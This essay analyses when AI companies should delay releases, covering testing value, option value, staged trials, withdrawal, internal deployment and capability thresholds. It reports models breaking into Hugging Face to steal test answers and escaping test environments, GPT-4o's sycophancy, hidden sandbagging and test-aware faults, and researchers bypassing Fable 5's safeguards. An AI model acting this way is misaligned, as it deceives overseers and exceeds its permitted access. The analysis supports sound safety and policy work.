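Evaluators could measure what longer testing finds by recording, for each serious fault, the day they found it, the hours of work and number of runs up to that point, and whether the company changed anything as a result. If most serious faults turned up in the first week across many models, the case for waiting months would be weak. If they kept turning up in the eighth week, as that tester's account of GPT-4 suggests, testing for only a few days would be hard to defend. OpenAI's system card gives the length of Apollo's three-day test, but not when Apollo found each problem.

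With such a record, evaluators could estimate how much they had yet to find. Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good devised a method for this during their wartime codebreaking, and ecologists now use it to estimate how many species a survey has missed. Suppose evaluators complete 10,000 runs and find 12 kinds of serious fault, five of which appeared only once. The chance that the next run reveals a new kind is about 5 in 10,000, so doubling the testing should reveal up to about five more kinds. If every kind had appeared many times, another 10,000 runs of the same tests would probably add little. The method can't count faults that the tests can't trigger, such as those that appear only when a model detects no sign of testing.

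Evaluators can study hidden faults by planting some. One team trains a model to conceal an ability or a bad habit, and a second team, which doesn't know what the first has done, tries to find it. AISI has used such an exercise to compare ten ways of detecting deliberate underperformance. Repeating it with different time limits would show how the chance of catching a dangerous model grows from week to week. Suppose the second team catches 60% of the planted faults after one week and 90% after four. If evaluators initially thought a model had a 10% chance of being dangerous, a clean result would lower that chance to about 4% after one week and about 1% after four. A company could then weigh that difference against a three-week delay. However, planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, so these catch rates would probably overstate how well evaluators would do in practice.

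## What a delay costs and when it is worth it

Three more weeks of testing might lower the chance that a model is dangerous from 4% to 1%. Whether that justifies the delay depends on how much harm a dangerous model would do and what people lose while they wait. A simple way to decide is to estimate both in dollars and compare them.

### A rule for one more week

Let $p$ be the chance that the finished model has a serious fault nobody has found, and $d$ the chance that another week of testing finds the fault if it exists. Let $H$ be the harm the company avoids by finding it before release, and $B$ the benefit lost by releasing a week later. The company should wait another week if

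$$p \times d \times H > B$$

Suppose the company with the new coding model puts $p$ at 2%, $H$ at $50 billion and $B$ at $40 million. Its testers have a 10% chance of finding the fault in the first week, and the chance halves every week because they try their best ideas first. (All these numbers are invented.)

| Week | Chance of finding the fault | Expected harm avoided | Benefit lost |
|---|---|---|---|
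| **1** | 10% | $100 million | $40 million |
| **2** | 5% | $50 million | $40 million |
| **3** | 2.5% | $25 million | $40 million |

Waiting is worth its cost for two weeks. The table keeps $p$ at 2%, though it should fall slightly after a week of testing that finds nothing. With that correction, the second week is worth about $45 million, so the answer is still two weeks. The correction matters more when testing stays productive. If the chance of finding the fault fell by only a tenth each week, the company would wait nine weeks with $p$ fixed but five with $p$ updated.

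In the original example, doubling $H$ adds only one week to the wait. Amodei (2026) worried in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. If $H$ is $300 billion, six times the harm in the original example, the company should wait four weeks. That is only two weeks longer, because testers find so little by then.

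The company can use the rule to decide whether to test for one more week, but not whether to release the model at all. After two clean weeks $p$ is still about 1.7%, so the expected harm from releasing the model is about $860 million. If a better model will replace it in 26 weeks, the benefit of releasing it is about $1.04 billion, which outweighs the expected harm. If the replacement is only 20 weeks away, the benefit falls to $800 million, and the company should hold the model back until it can be made safer.

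Week-by-week reasoning also fails for a test that gives no answer until it ends. If the laboratory study takes 16 weeks, the company learns nothing until the last week, so it has to compare the cost of the whole delay, $640 million, with the value of the result. A perfect study would be worth $1 billion (2% of $50 billion), so this one is worth waiting for only if it has at least a 64% chance of revealing the fault. If a limited release to vetted customers provided half the benefit at almost no risk, holding back the general release would cost $320 million, and a 32% chance would be enough.

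Anthropic faced a much easier version of this choice in February 2025. Shortly before Claude 3.7 Sonnet was due to go on sale, safety staff warned that it might help someone make biological weapons. According to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which summarises a Bloomberg report, Amodei delayed the release while the team ran more tests. After almost a week, they concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it. Amodei called the decision painful because competitors were about to release models too. But a short delay is easiest to defend in cases like this, where staff have a specific worry and a test that can address it within days.

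### When the test cannot find the fault

A model that is hard to test may have a higher $p$, because weak tests have ruled out less, and this favours waiting. But a test that is unlikely to find the fault has a low $d$, which favours not waiting for it. If $d$ is zero, another week of the same testing has no benefit, however large the possible harm.

The risk remains, though. With the numbers above, the expected harm from releasing the model untested is $1 billion. If the company delays the release, it has to find a better use for the time.

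The developer could use the delay to build a better test. If that took six weeks and the new test had a 30% chance of finding the fault, the test would be worth $300 million and the delay would cost $240 million. The developer could also improve the safeguards, which can reduce the harm even if nobody finds the fault. Eight weeks spent on a misuse classifier that prevents 40% of the expected harm would save $400 million at a cost of $320 million. Both delays are worthwhile on these invented numbers, but neither would be if the work took twice as long.

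Amodei applies similar reasoning to slowing AI development as a whole. In his September essay, he writes that the question about the pauses people proposed in 2023 was always "what would you do with the extra time?" The models of that period could not deceive people or carry out cyberattacks to any significant degree, so he thinks researchers could have learned little from them about controlling dangerous models. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, and that an extra year or two to study them could greatly reduce the risk. He may be too dismissive of the 2023 proposals, since governments could have used the time to hire evaluators. Still, anyone who proposes a delay should be able to say what they would do with the extra time.

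### Keeping an irreversible choice open

Waiting can be worthwhile even when releasing the model today would do more good than harm on average. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed why in a 1974 paper about developing unspoiled land. A landowner who waits can still build next year, but one who builds can't restore the wilderness if it later turns out to be more valuable. If better information is coming, keeping the choice open has value, which economists call option value.

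Suppose the coding company is thinking of publishing its model's weights. If the model is safe, publication produces $1 billion of benefit. If it is dangerous, which has a 5% chance, publication causes $9 billion of harm. The expected value of publishing today is

$$0.95 \times 1 - 0.05 \times 9 = 0.5 \text{ billion dollars}$$

A company choosing between publishing today and never publishing would publish. But suppose research already under way will show within a year whether the model is dangerous, and a year's delay loses a fifth of the benefit. Waiting, then publishing only if the model is safe, is worth $0.95 \times 0.8 = 0.76$ billion dollars, which is $260 million more than publishing today. This calculation does not assume that the company is risk-averse.

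The answer changes if the company can withdraw the model after release. Suppose it offers the model through a hosted service instead, and could shut it down after $1 billion of harm if it proved dangerous. Releasing today is then worth $0.95 - 0.05 = 0.9$ billion dollars, which is better than waiting.

The argument for waiting also requires the company to learn more about the danger during the delay. If people can discover the danger only by using the model, a company that holds it back for a year can still choose whether to release it, but knows no more about the danger than it did at the start.

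### Two views of how people learn about harm

Much of the disagreement among economists comes from that last condition. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, imagine a planner deciding when each part of the economy should adopt a new technology that improves faster than the old one. It may also turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If that happens, some sectors will be unable to switch back. The planner should let a sector adopt the technology when

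$$\alpha Q_N - Q_O > \mu\lambda\eta\left[\frac{Q_O}{\rho-g_O}+\frac{(\delta-\alpha)\,Q_N}{\rho-g_N}\right]$$

The left side is the immediate gain from switching, where $Q_N$ and $Q_O$ are the quality of the new and old technologies and $\alpha$ is how well the new one suits the sector. On the right, $\mu$ is the current belief that a disaster will ever happen, $\lambda$ is how quickly it would arrive, and $\eta$ is the chance that the sector couldn't switch back. The bracket contains the lasting loss to a stuck sector, which depends on the damage $\delta$, the growth rates $g_O$ and $g_N$, and the rate $\rho$ at which the planner discounts the future.

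Like the rule for one more week, this weighs a benefit against a probability times a harm. If every sector could always switch back, $\eta$ would be zero, and each could adopt the technology as soon as it was better than the old one. When switching back may be impossible, the planner should start with the sectors where damage would be smallest. Each year without a disaster lowers $\mu$, so more sectors can follow, usually slowly at first and then faster.

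Acemoglu and Lensman also conclude that faster improvement can be a reason to adopt a technology more slowly. They assume that damage grows with the technology's abilities, so a sector that cannot stop using a rapidly improving technology suffers rapidly growing harm. The future benefits are so large that a short delay loses only a small part of them. This weakens the claim that AI is too beneficial to delay, but it depends on the damage exceeding the benefit after a disaster.

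They assume that society learns about the danger at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. Their reason is that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, questions this assumption. His paper *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (2025) shows that if regulators learn about harms from real use, faster adoption is generally better because it reveals the harms sooner. The case for faster adoption is stronger when adoption is reversible. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* explains that earlier adoption then brings both earlier benefits and earlier warnings.

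Each assumption fits some of what has happened with AI. OpenAI learned from customers that people would use GPT-3 to advertise dubious medicines. But the laboratory trial of how much AI helps beginners with biology needed 153 volunteers rather than millions of customers. *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans, 2024) recommends small-scale experiments that reveal harms while people can still limit the damage, rather than releasing everything.

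In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) work out when it is worthwhile to try an AI product on a limited group before releasing it to everyone. Their model assumes that the developer is more optimistic about the harms than the rest of society. A trial is valuable when people are very uncertain about the harm and the developer can still withdraw the product. They recommend that a regulator first decide whether to require a trial, then use the results to approve the product or withdraw it.

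They prefer this to taxing the harm, because a developer who sincerely believes its product is harmless expects to pay almost no tax and releases it. The regulator can't correct for this by raising the tax, since it doesn't know what the developer believes. Liability has the same weakness, because it deters a company only to the extent that the company expects to do harm.

Their model assumes that if $\kappa$ users are enough to guarantee useful information, a trial with $m$ users produces it with probability $(m/\kappa)^\alpha$, where $\alpha$ (unrelated to the $\alpha$ above) is smaller when small groups are more informative. Suppose 10,000 users would be enough and the company tries 100. The chance of learning something useful is 10% if $\alpha$ is 0.5 but 63% if $\alpha$ is 0.1. A company could estimate $\alpha$ for common faults from earlier trials. But a trial with 100 cooperative customers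 may reveal nothing about a fault that only a malicious user would exploit.

They also assume that harm to other people rises in proportion to the number of users, so a trial with a thousandth of the users does a thousandth of the harm. This is reasonable for political misinformation, but one user could be enough to start an epidemic. Their model therefore gives a stronger case for small trials when harm builds up across many users than when the risk is the kind of catastrophe that worries Russell.

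### Which people a delay slows down

When the danger is misuse, a delay helps only if it keeps the model from the people who would misuse it. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, points out that a state agency or a well-funded criminal group might steal the model, copy its abilities through a hosted service, or use a similar foreign model. The volunteers who maintain widely used software often can't do any of these things. Holding the model back could then delay the defenders longer than the attackers.

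Commey gives each group a rate $\lambda$ at which it obtains an adequate substitute for the model. The probability that a group still has no substitute after $t$ years is $e^{-\lambda t}$, and only in that case would a release make a difference to it. In his illustrative baseline, sophisticated attackers take about 1.05 years on average to find one and defenders about 1.43. After a year, the attackers have a 39% chance of still lacking a substitute and the defenders 50%. If both groups find the model equally useful, releasing it would help the defenders more.

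Release can easily help attackers more than defenders. When Commey assumes that defenders find substitutes much faster than attackers, release adds about 3.7 times as much ability to attackers as to defenders. A model can also be more useful for attack than for defence. Some attackers have neither the money nor the skill to find a substitute, so a delay works well against them. Commey treats these opportunists separately and says that a faster-moving adversary isn't enough to justify release.

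Companies sometimes give defenders a model before everyone else, so that they can repair their systems. This gives them a real head start only if they finish before attackers find a substitute and before the general release. If defenders deploy protection at rate $\mu$ and the early-access period lasts $\tau$ years, the chance is

$$\frac{\mu}{\mu+\lambda_S}\left(1-e^{-(\mu+\lambda_S)\tau}\right)$$

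where $\lambda_S$ is the sophisticated attackers' rate. With Commey's baseline values, a four-month period has about a 50% chance of working. If defenders are slow and attackers quick ($\mu = 0.5$ and $\lambda_S = 4$), a full year has only an 11% chance, and no extension could raise it above one in nine. The company would do better to help the defenders install their repairs faster than to give them more months.

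Commey also compares four policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Open weights with safeguards are best in 43.6% of them, early access for defenders followed by open release in 31.3%, permanently controlled access in 18.3%, and open weights with minimal restrictions in 6.8%. These percentages are not the chances that each policy is right. Controlled access is best in 32.3% of cases when he lets the assumptions vary more widely, and in 7.7% when he narrows them. The comparison is more useful for finding which assumptions matter than for choosing a policy.

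The model also assumes that a laboratory already has a "dual-use" system, one that helps both attackers and defenders, and it takes the cost of a catastrophe as given. It is less useful to a company whose AI model may do damage without any attacker. OpenAI's models, for example, broke into Hugging Face during a test, and they would have been no safer to release if criminals had access to a foreign substitute.

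### What companies lose by waiting

AI companies have reason to worry about even short delays. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that a model stays at the top for a median of about seven weeks, and that open-weight models trail the best models by about four months. According to WPXI, Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, or more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

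Anthropic's Mythos models are the clearest example of a company giving up some of its lead. Anthropic had them in February 2026 but gave access only to a small group of partners until June, when it released them generally with stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, quotes Amodei as saying, "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead." In October, Anthropic said that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. So even if Anthropic had never released Mythos, attackers who could use GLM-5.3 would have waited at most about eight months for nearly the same capability.

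Amodei offered his estimate while defending Anthropic against a critic, and he gave no figure for lost sales. Others have suggested reasons for the delay that would mean Anthropic gave up less. In April, Big Technology asked in *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?* whether the talk of danger was marketing, or a cover for having too few computers to serve the public. If Anthropic couldn't have served many more customers anyway, holding the model back cost it much less than four months of sales. But Anthropic has also warned investors in its stock-market filing, as Tech Trenches notes, that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce revenue.

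Investors did not seem troubled when Anthropic announced its delays on 30 November. Its shares rose about 7% when the market opened, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026), and were up 15.9% by the close, according to WPXI. However, one day's share price is poor evidence that caution is good for business.

The index company MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at that day's close, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes*, and funds that track an index have to buy the shares in it. But joining an index doesn't guarantee a rise. SpaceX shares fell nearly 7% on the day they joined the Nasdaq 100, according to The Standard's *Anthropic secures Nasdaq 100 spot after volatile post-IPO ride* (2026). Nolan also mentions weekend rumours, which Anthropic had not confirmed, that the company had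 found a way to use AI to defeat encryption.

Anthropic's shares had been trading for only 11 days and were already volatile. *Anthropic-Aktie vor dem Sprung in den NASDAQ 100* (2026) reports that they ranged from about $74 to $123 in little more than a week. Investors had also known about the pretraining delay since October, and Anthropic was still releasing other models. The share price therefore shows, at most, that the announcement didn't cause a collapse.

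If the rule is meant to serve everyone, its $B$ also differs from the company's own loss. Suppose a competitor starts selling an equally good model in week five. Customers then lose very little from further delay, because they can buy the other model, but the company that waited may keep losing sales for months. The company also gains less from testing if it expects to pay for only a tenth of the damage. The first week of testing in the example is then worth $10 million to it rather than $100 million, so it won't wait at all. Acemoglu and Lensman likewise conclude that private firms adopt a risky technology too quickly when they bear only part of the damage.

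Amodei would add that a delay may leave everyone worse off if it hands the lead to a less careful company. He argues in his November essay that a careful company can pull its competitors towards better practices, and that it does this more effectively when it is ahead. He admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field, so losing the lead could do good or harm. The argument is also convenient for any company that believes it is the careful one.

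### Numbers that would narrow the disagreement

People can agree on a delay without agreeing on every number. In the original example, the first week is worth waiting for if $p$ is above 0.8%, and the second if it is above 1.6%. Someone who thinks there is a 1% chance of a serious fault would wait one week, and someone who thinks it is 2% would wait two. Someone who thinks it is 0.1% would release the model immediately, and no small adjustment to the testing schedule would satisfy both that person and the other two.

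The chance and size of a catastrophe will remain partly a matter of judgement, but companies could measure several of the other quantities. They could estimate $B$ by checking how much more customers accomplish with a new model than with the one it replaces, and how soon a competitor offers something equivalent. They could estimate $d$ from records of when testers find each serious fault.

For misuse, Commey proposes estimating how long each group would take to find an adequate substitute and how quickly defenders deploy new protections. The dates when comparable models appear would help with the first estimate, although they would leave out thefts and secret foreign models. Security teams could supply much of the data for the second by recording when they received a model and when they finished the repairs it led to.

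Better records would also help resolve Gans's disagreement with Acemoglu and Lensman. Whenever a serious harm was found after a release, investigators could ask whether a test or a small trial would have revealed it. If the answer were usually yes, companies would have good reason to run such tests and trials before a general release. If many harms appeared only after millions of people had used a model, waiting would reveal less, and the company's ability to withdraw the model would matter more.

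## Whether a release can be undone and whether harm begins earlier

A company can take more risk with a release that it can reverse. How much more depends on how soon it notices a fault, how quickly it can withdraw the model and how much harm remains afterwards. People who argue about release dates also tend to assume that a model does little harm before release, which became harder to believe in July 2026.

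### Withdrawing a hosted model

In April 2025 an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered people, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday its staff could see something was wrong, and late that night they changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

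The faulty update was therefore in public use for about five days. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week. If the update had seriously harmed one in a million of them, up to 500 people would have suffered before the rollback was complete.

Before the launch, a few of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. But the company had no test for sycophancy, its other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI went ahead, and later called this the wrong decision. The small trial didn't reveal the sycophancy because it mainly measured whether people liked the model, and people often like flattery. OpenAI has since promised to block launches over behaviour problems even when it can't measure them precisely.

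Noticing a fault early usually matters more than being able to remove the model quickly. Suppose a fault does $10 million of harm a day and the company needs two days to remove the model. If the company notices the fault on day three, the harm totals $50 million. If it notices on day 60, the total is $620 million, and removing the model instantly would save only $20 million. GPT-4o's fault showed up in ordinary conversations, so OpenAI found it within days, but hidden misuse could go on for much longer.

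Anthropic's experience in June 2026 shows that a company can also switch off a new model very quickly, though doing so is very disruptive. On 9 June it released Fable 5, which had strong safeguards and was for general use, and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, which went only to trusted partners. At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received a government order barring foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either one. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, said the company was removing access for everyone. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

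The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tried could write the same code. It still trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless coding requests. The government let some American organisations use Mythos again from 26 June, and lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. Fable came back the next day, after being unavailable for 19 days.

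If Anthropic is right about the weaker models, the suspension prevented little harm, because attackers could have used those models instead. Anthropic is not a neutral judge, but it says US government researchers tested its old and new safeguards and found both extremely strong. It also complained that a general standard of recalling widely used models over one narrow weakness would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It does think the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law.

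The intervention also affected a competitor. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that OpenAI, at the government's request, first offered GPT-5.6 Sol only to partners the administration had approved. A company that relies on being able to withdraw a model should therefore allow for the harm from mistaken withdrawals as well as late ones.

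### Releasing weights that nobody can recall

OpenAI was more cautious about a model it could not withdraw. In July 2025, about a week before the company planned to publish the weights of its first open model in years, Sam Altman announced a delay for more safety tests and a review of "high-risk areas", without giving a new date. He wrote that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back", as Gizmodo (2025) reported.

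OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b on 5 August, about three weeks later than planned. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) warns that determined attackers could retrain the models to remove their refusals. Testing only the published versions would therefore not have been enough.

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, describe how OpenAI's researchers trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, as an attacker would. For biology they gave it web browsing and tasks related to creating a biological threat, and for hacking they trained it on security competitions. The resulting versions still did worse than OpenAI's o3, which was below the level at which OpenAI's policy requires stronger protections. They were at most slightly better at biology than open models already available to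 download. These results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

This is a sensible test for an irreversible release, but it has two weaknesses. Attackers have years to improve the model, using methods that OpenAI's researchers did not have in 2025. Comparing each release with existing open models can also permit a large increase in risk through many small steps. If each new open model helps attackers 10% more than the last, every increase looks minor, but ten releases multiply the help by about 2.6.

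*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts gpt-oss-120b with GPT-4o. People were downloading gpt-oss-120b more than 3 million times a month, and nobody has a reliable way to stop them using or sharing their copies. A developer that finds a fault can stop distributing the model and publish a corrected one, but it can't make anyone switch. Users can easily turn off filters supplied with an open model, and people have retrained thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards.

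A developer can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. Casper and colleagues report that filtering the training data has greatly reduced some models' knowledge of biological threats, and in one case the filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used in training. But filtering did not work when Wallace and colleagues tried it on gpt-oss. Developers can also offer partial access before publishing the weights, which lets them watch for unexpected uses while they can still change their plans. However, customers of a hosted service can't do everything that an attacker with the weights can.

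Permanence has advantages too. A hospital that ran gpt-oss on its own computers could have kept using it regardless of what OpenAI or the government decided. Open weights also let independent researchers study a model without the developer's permission. These benefits are a reason to publish a model that has passed a demanding test, but they don't make a mistaken publication easier to correct.

### What remains after withdrawal

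Even if a developer can shut a model down completely, doing so doesn't undo harm the model has already caused. If the model persuaded someone to stop taking medication, returning to the previous version won't restore that person's health. Someone who has learned from it how to make a weapon will still know how, and a company can't make its records private again after a thief has copied them.

Stolen weights are like open weights, except that the thief may keep them secret. The developer can shut down its service, but the thief can go on using the model without safeguards. A hosted release is therefore reversible only if the developer keeps the weights secure. The weights are worth stealing even before a release, though a release can make theft more attractive by showing everyone what the model can do.

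Users also come to depend on a model, so a release that would be easy to undo in its first week may be much harder to undo a year later. After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI wrote that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. A business may also have built its products around one model. Withdrawing the model then harms these users and businesses, which gives the developer more reason to delay. Developers can reduce this problem by keeping the previous model available, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o and Anthropic did with its older models.

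### Harm before anyone outside has the model

In January 2025, METR argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that testing a model just before release misses several serious dangers. Someone could steal the weights, an employee could misuse the model, or the model could pursue goals of its own while the company is training or using it. Researchers who handle dangerous pathogens must take strong security measures long before anyone turns their work into a product, and METR thinks developers of powerful AI should do the same.

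METR adds that training a model is less reversible than releasing it through a hosted service. A company can end the risk from its customers by ending their access, but someone could still steal the weights as long as the company has them, even if nobody is using the model. METR therefore wants companies to forecast what a model will be able to do before training it, and to test for dangerous abilities at least before widespread internal use.

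*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) likewise calls internal deployment a key source of both benefits and risks, because the most advanced systems will run inside AI companies before anyone else can use them. When the paper was published, this was mostly a forecast.

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 made the concern about harm before release much more concrete. OpenAI's models broke in to get the answers to a hacking test. For the test, OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals and turned off the classifiers that would protect a public version. One of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already begun to release. The other was more capable, and OpenAI (2026) says it was a research prototype that it had never intended to release, so no decision about the prototype's release could have prevented the harm.

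OpenAI could have acted sooner. The behaviour had emerged in its research environment more than two months before the break-in, according to the security news site CyberScoop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed and failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments. After the break-in, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the prototype and restricted researchers' access to it. These measures address the danger METR described, that a model can be harmful just because a company has it.

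### Whether release is still the important barrier

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research and helped write *AI Behind Closed Doors*, concluded from the incident that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm," in a post quoted by Axios. He argued that a smart model with bad goals would already do harm during training or internal tests.

He is probably right about that kind of model. A model that tries to escape doesn't need to be released first, and the company may give it better opportunities than customers would, such as access to internal systems and long tasks with few interruptions. Lawrence Chan, the former METR researcher, told Axios that earlier tests, tighter barriers and monitoring would all help, but he doubted that any of them would solve the underlying problem of containing something much smarter than its makers.

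Hobbhahn's conclusion goes too far as a claim about harm in general. Suppose one person in 100,000 would use a model to do something terrible. A company with 5,000 employees has about a 5% chance of employing such a person, but 500 million users would include about 5,000 of them. An employee might do more damage with a version that has no safeguards, but this is unlikely to make up for the difference in numbers. Release also leads to more accidents. The flattering version of GPT-4o worried a few testers at OpenAI and became a serious problem only when the public started using it.

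METR says that tests before release are probably necessary and that companies should not stop doing them. A company needs one set of checks before it trains a very capable model or uses it widely, and another before it gives the model to customers. The company learns little from the earlier checks about how millions of strangers will use the model.

### Holding a model back while using it

A company that delays a release often keeps using the model itself. The company with the new coding model might hold it back for three months but give it to every engineer, let it run overnight and connect it to the systems that store its weights. Customers couldn't misuse the model during the delay, but much of the risk of theft, misuse by staff and unauthorised actions by the model would remain. Outsiders might not know that the model existed, so they couldn't prepare for it or object.

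A shorter delay may be worthwhile if some of the harm would happen even without a release. In the earlier example, a serious fault would do $50 billion of harm, and each week of delay cost $40 million. Suppose $20 billion of that harm would come from internal use whether or not the company released the model. Delaying the release could then prevent only the other $30 billion. The first week of testing would be worth $60 million instead of $100 million, and the second $30 million instead of $50 million. The company should then delay the release for one week rather than two, because the second week would cost more than it is worth.

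The internal risk needs a separate response. The company could limit who uses the model and for what, monitor its actions, keep it away from sensitive systems or stop using it until the tests are finished. Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model in some of its research is a limit of this kind. With these measures, the company gives up work the model could have done. If it is willing to delay access for customers but not for its own engineers, it should be able to explain why the danger comes mainly from customers.

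### Records that would show where harm begins

AI companies could test Hobbhahn's claim by recording whether each serious incident happened during training, in a test, in internal use, after a limited release or after a general one. They would also need to record how much the model was used at each stage and which safeguards were on. Ten incidents in a million internal runs would be much more worrying than ten in a billion customer conversations, unless the incidents with customers did far more damage.

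A simple count of known incidents would probably understate the harm before release. Millions of people can notice a fault in a public model, but the public usually learns about a fault in an internal model only if the company finds and reports it. Independent auditors could reduce this bias by examining a random sample of internal records. If most of the severe incidents they found came from models acting on their own before release, companies would have good reason to move money and staff from release testing to internal security. Release would still be the best place to stop severe incidents if most of them came from customers.

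For each incident, investigators should also record when the first sign appeared, when somebody recognised it, when the company decided to act and when the model or feature became unavailable. OpenAI recognised the fault in its GPT-4o update about three days after the release began, and took about two more days to remove the update. In the Hugging Face break-in, the behaviour first appeared more than two months before the harm. Companies could measure the time from decision to removal without waiting for an accident, by practising withdrawing a hosted model and timing how long it takes to move customers to the previous one.

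## Release criteria based on estimates of capability

Large AI companies mostly decide whether to release a model by using capability thresholds, which are stated levels of dangerous ability that require stronger protections. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before releasing a model that reaches the "High" level. A model that reaches the "Critical" level also requires safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

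A company can still release a model that crosses a capability threshold, but it then has to show that its safeguards will prevent the harm, because it can no longer argue that the model is unable to cause it.

Whether a model is judged to have reached a threshold can depend on how the threshold is worded. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes two ways a model can reach the company's Critical level for hacking. It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Two careful evaluators could agree on everything a model did in a test and still disagree about whether it exploited flaws in "many" systems.

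A numerical threshold avoids that argument but may measure the wrong thing. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's November proposal for shared safety standards would base thresholds on perplexity, together with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the figures are hard to compare between companies and don't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. A model might therefore learn to carry out a break-in through such reasoning with no change in its perplexity. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's figures, which come from its internal code.

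### Shown to be above, or shown to be below

A threshold also needs a rule for uncertain results. Suppose the company with the new coding model sets its threshold at a rise of three percentage points in a beginner's chance of completing the laboratory work. The 2025 trial with 153 beginners found no benefit from AI but could not exclude a rise of up to about five points. If the company's own study gave the same result, the company could not tell whether the model was above or below the threshold.

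| Result of the study | Stronger protections only if the model is shown to be above | Stronger protections unless the model is shown to be below |
|---|---|---|
| **Every plausible value is below three points** | Ordinary protections | Ordinary protections |
| **Plausible values fall on both sides** | Ordinary protections | Stronger protections |
| **Every plausible value is above three points** | Stronger protections | Stronger protections |

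The two rules differ only in the middle row, where the results of hard tests usually fall. A small or badly run study produces a wide range of plausible values, and that imprecision favours the company under the first rule but counts against the company under the second.

Ruling out a capability means showing, with a stated level of confidence, that a model is below a threshold. To rule out a three-point rise with 95% confidence, the company would need about 340 people in each group, assuming both groups did equally well. The trial had about 77. If the company can't afford the larger study, the second rule still lets it sell the model, but only with the stronger protections. This rule is much milder than Russell's, under which a company can't sell its model without evidence of safety.

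### How much margin to leave

The company should also act before a model's measured capability reaches the dangerous level, because testers may have underestimated the model and it may improve before they test it again. The safety margin is the gap between the level that triggers action and the level thought dangerous.

Let $D$ be the dangerous level and $M$ the ability that testers measure. If weak elicitation can understate ability by a factor $e$, the true ability may be as high as $eM$. If ability can then grow by a factor $g$ before the next test, it may reach $geM$. To be sure of acting before the model reaches $D$, the company must act as soon as

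$$M \ge \frac{D}{g\,e}$$

If ability can double between tests and true ability may be 1.5 times what elicitation shows, then $ge = 3$ and the company must act when measured ability reaches one third of the dangerous level. Suppose the company considers a model dangerous if it can complete hacking tasks that take an expert 30 hours. It should act when the model's measured limit is 10 hours, because the true limit could already be 15 hours and could reach 30 before the next test.

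More frequent testing allows a smaller margin. If ability doubles every four months and the company tests every month, $g$ is only about 1.19, and the company can wait to act until measured ability reaches 56% of the dangerous level. But it can never wait beyond two thirds of that level, because frequent testing does not correct weak elicitation. Slow preparation requires a larger margin. If the company tests every four months and then needs another four months to build the protections, ability can quadruple in that time, so the company must act at one sixth of the dangerous level.

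The factors for better tools and for growth are both guesses. Better tools multiplied GPT-4 Turbo's score on software flaws by about 14, so an allowance of 1.5 would have been far too small. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) doubt that anyone can justify a value for growth. Companies look for "precursor" abilities that should appear before the dangerous ones, but nobody can predict how large the gap will be, and the two might even appear together. The calculation also needs a scale on which doubling is meaningful. Task length works, but an exam score doesn't, because a model that scores 60% can't double its score.

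### Acting without proof

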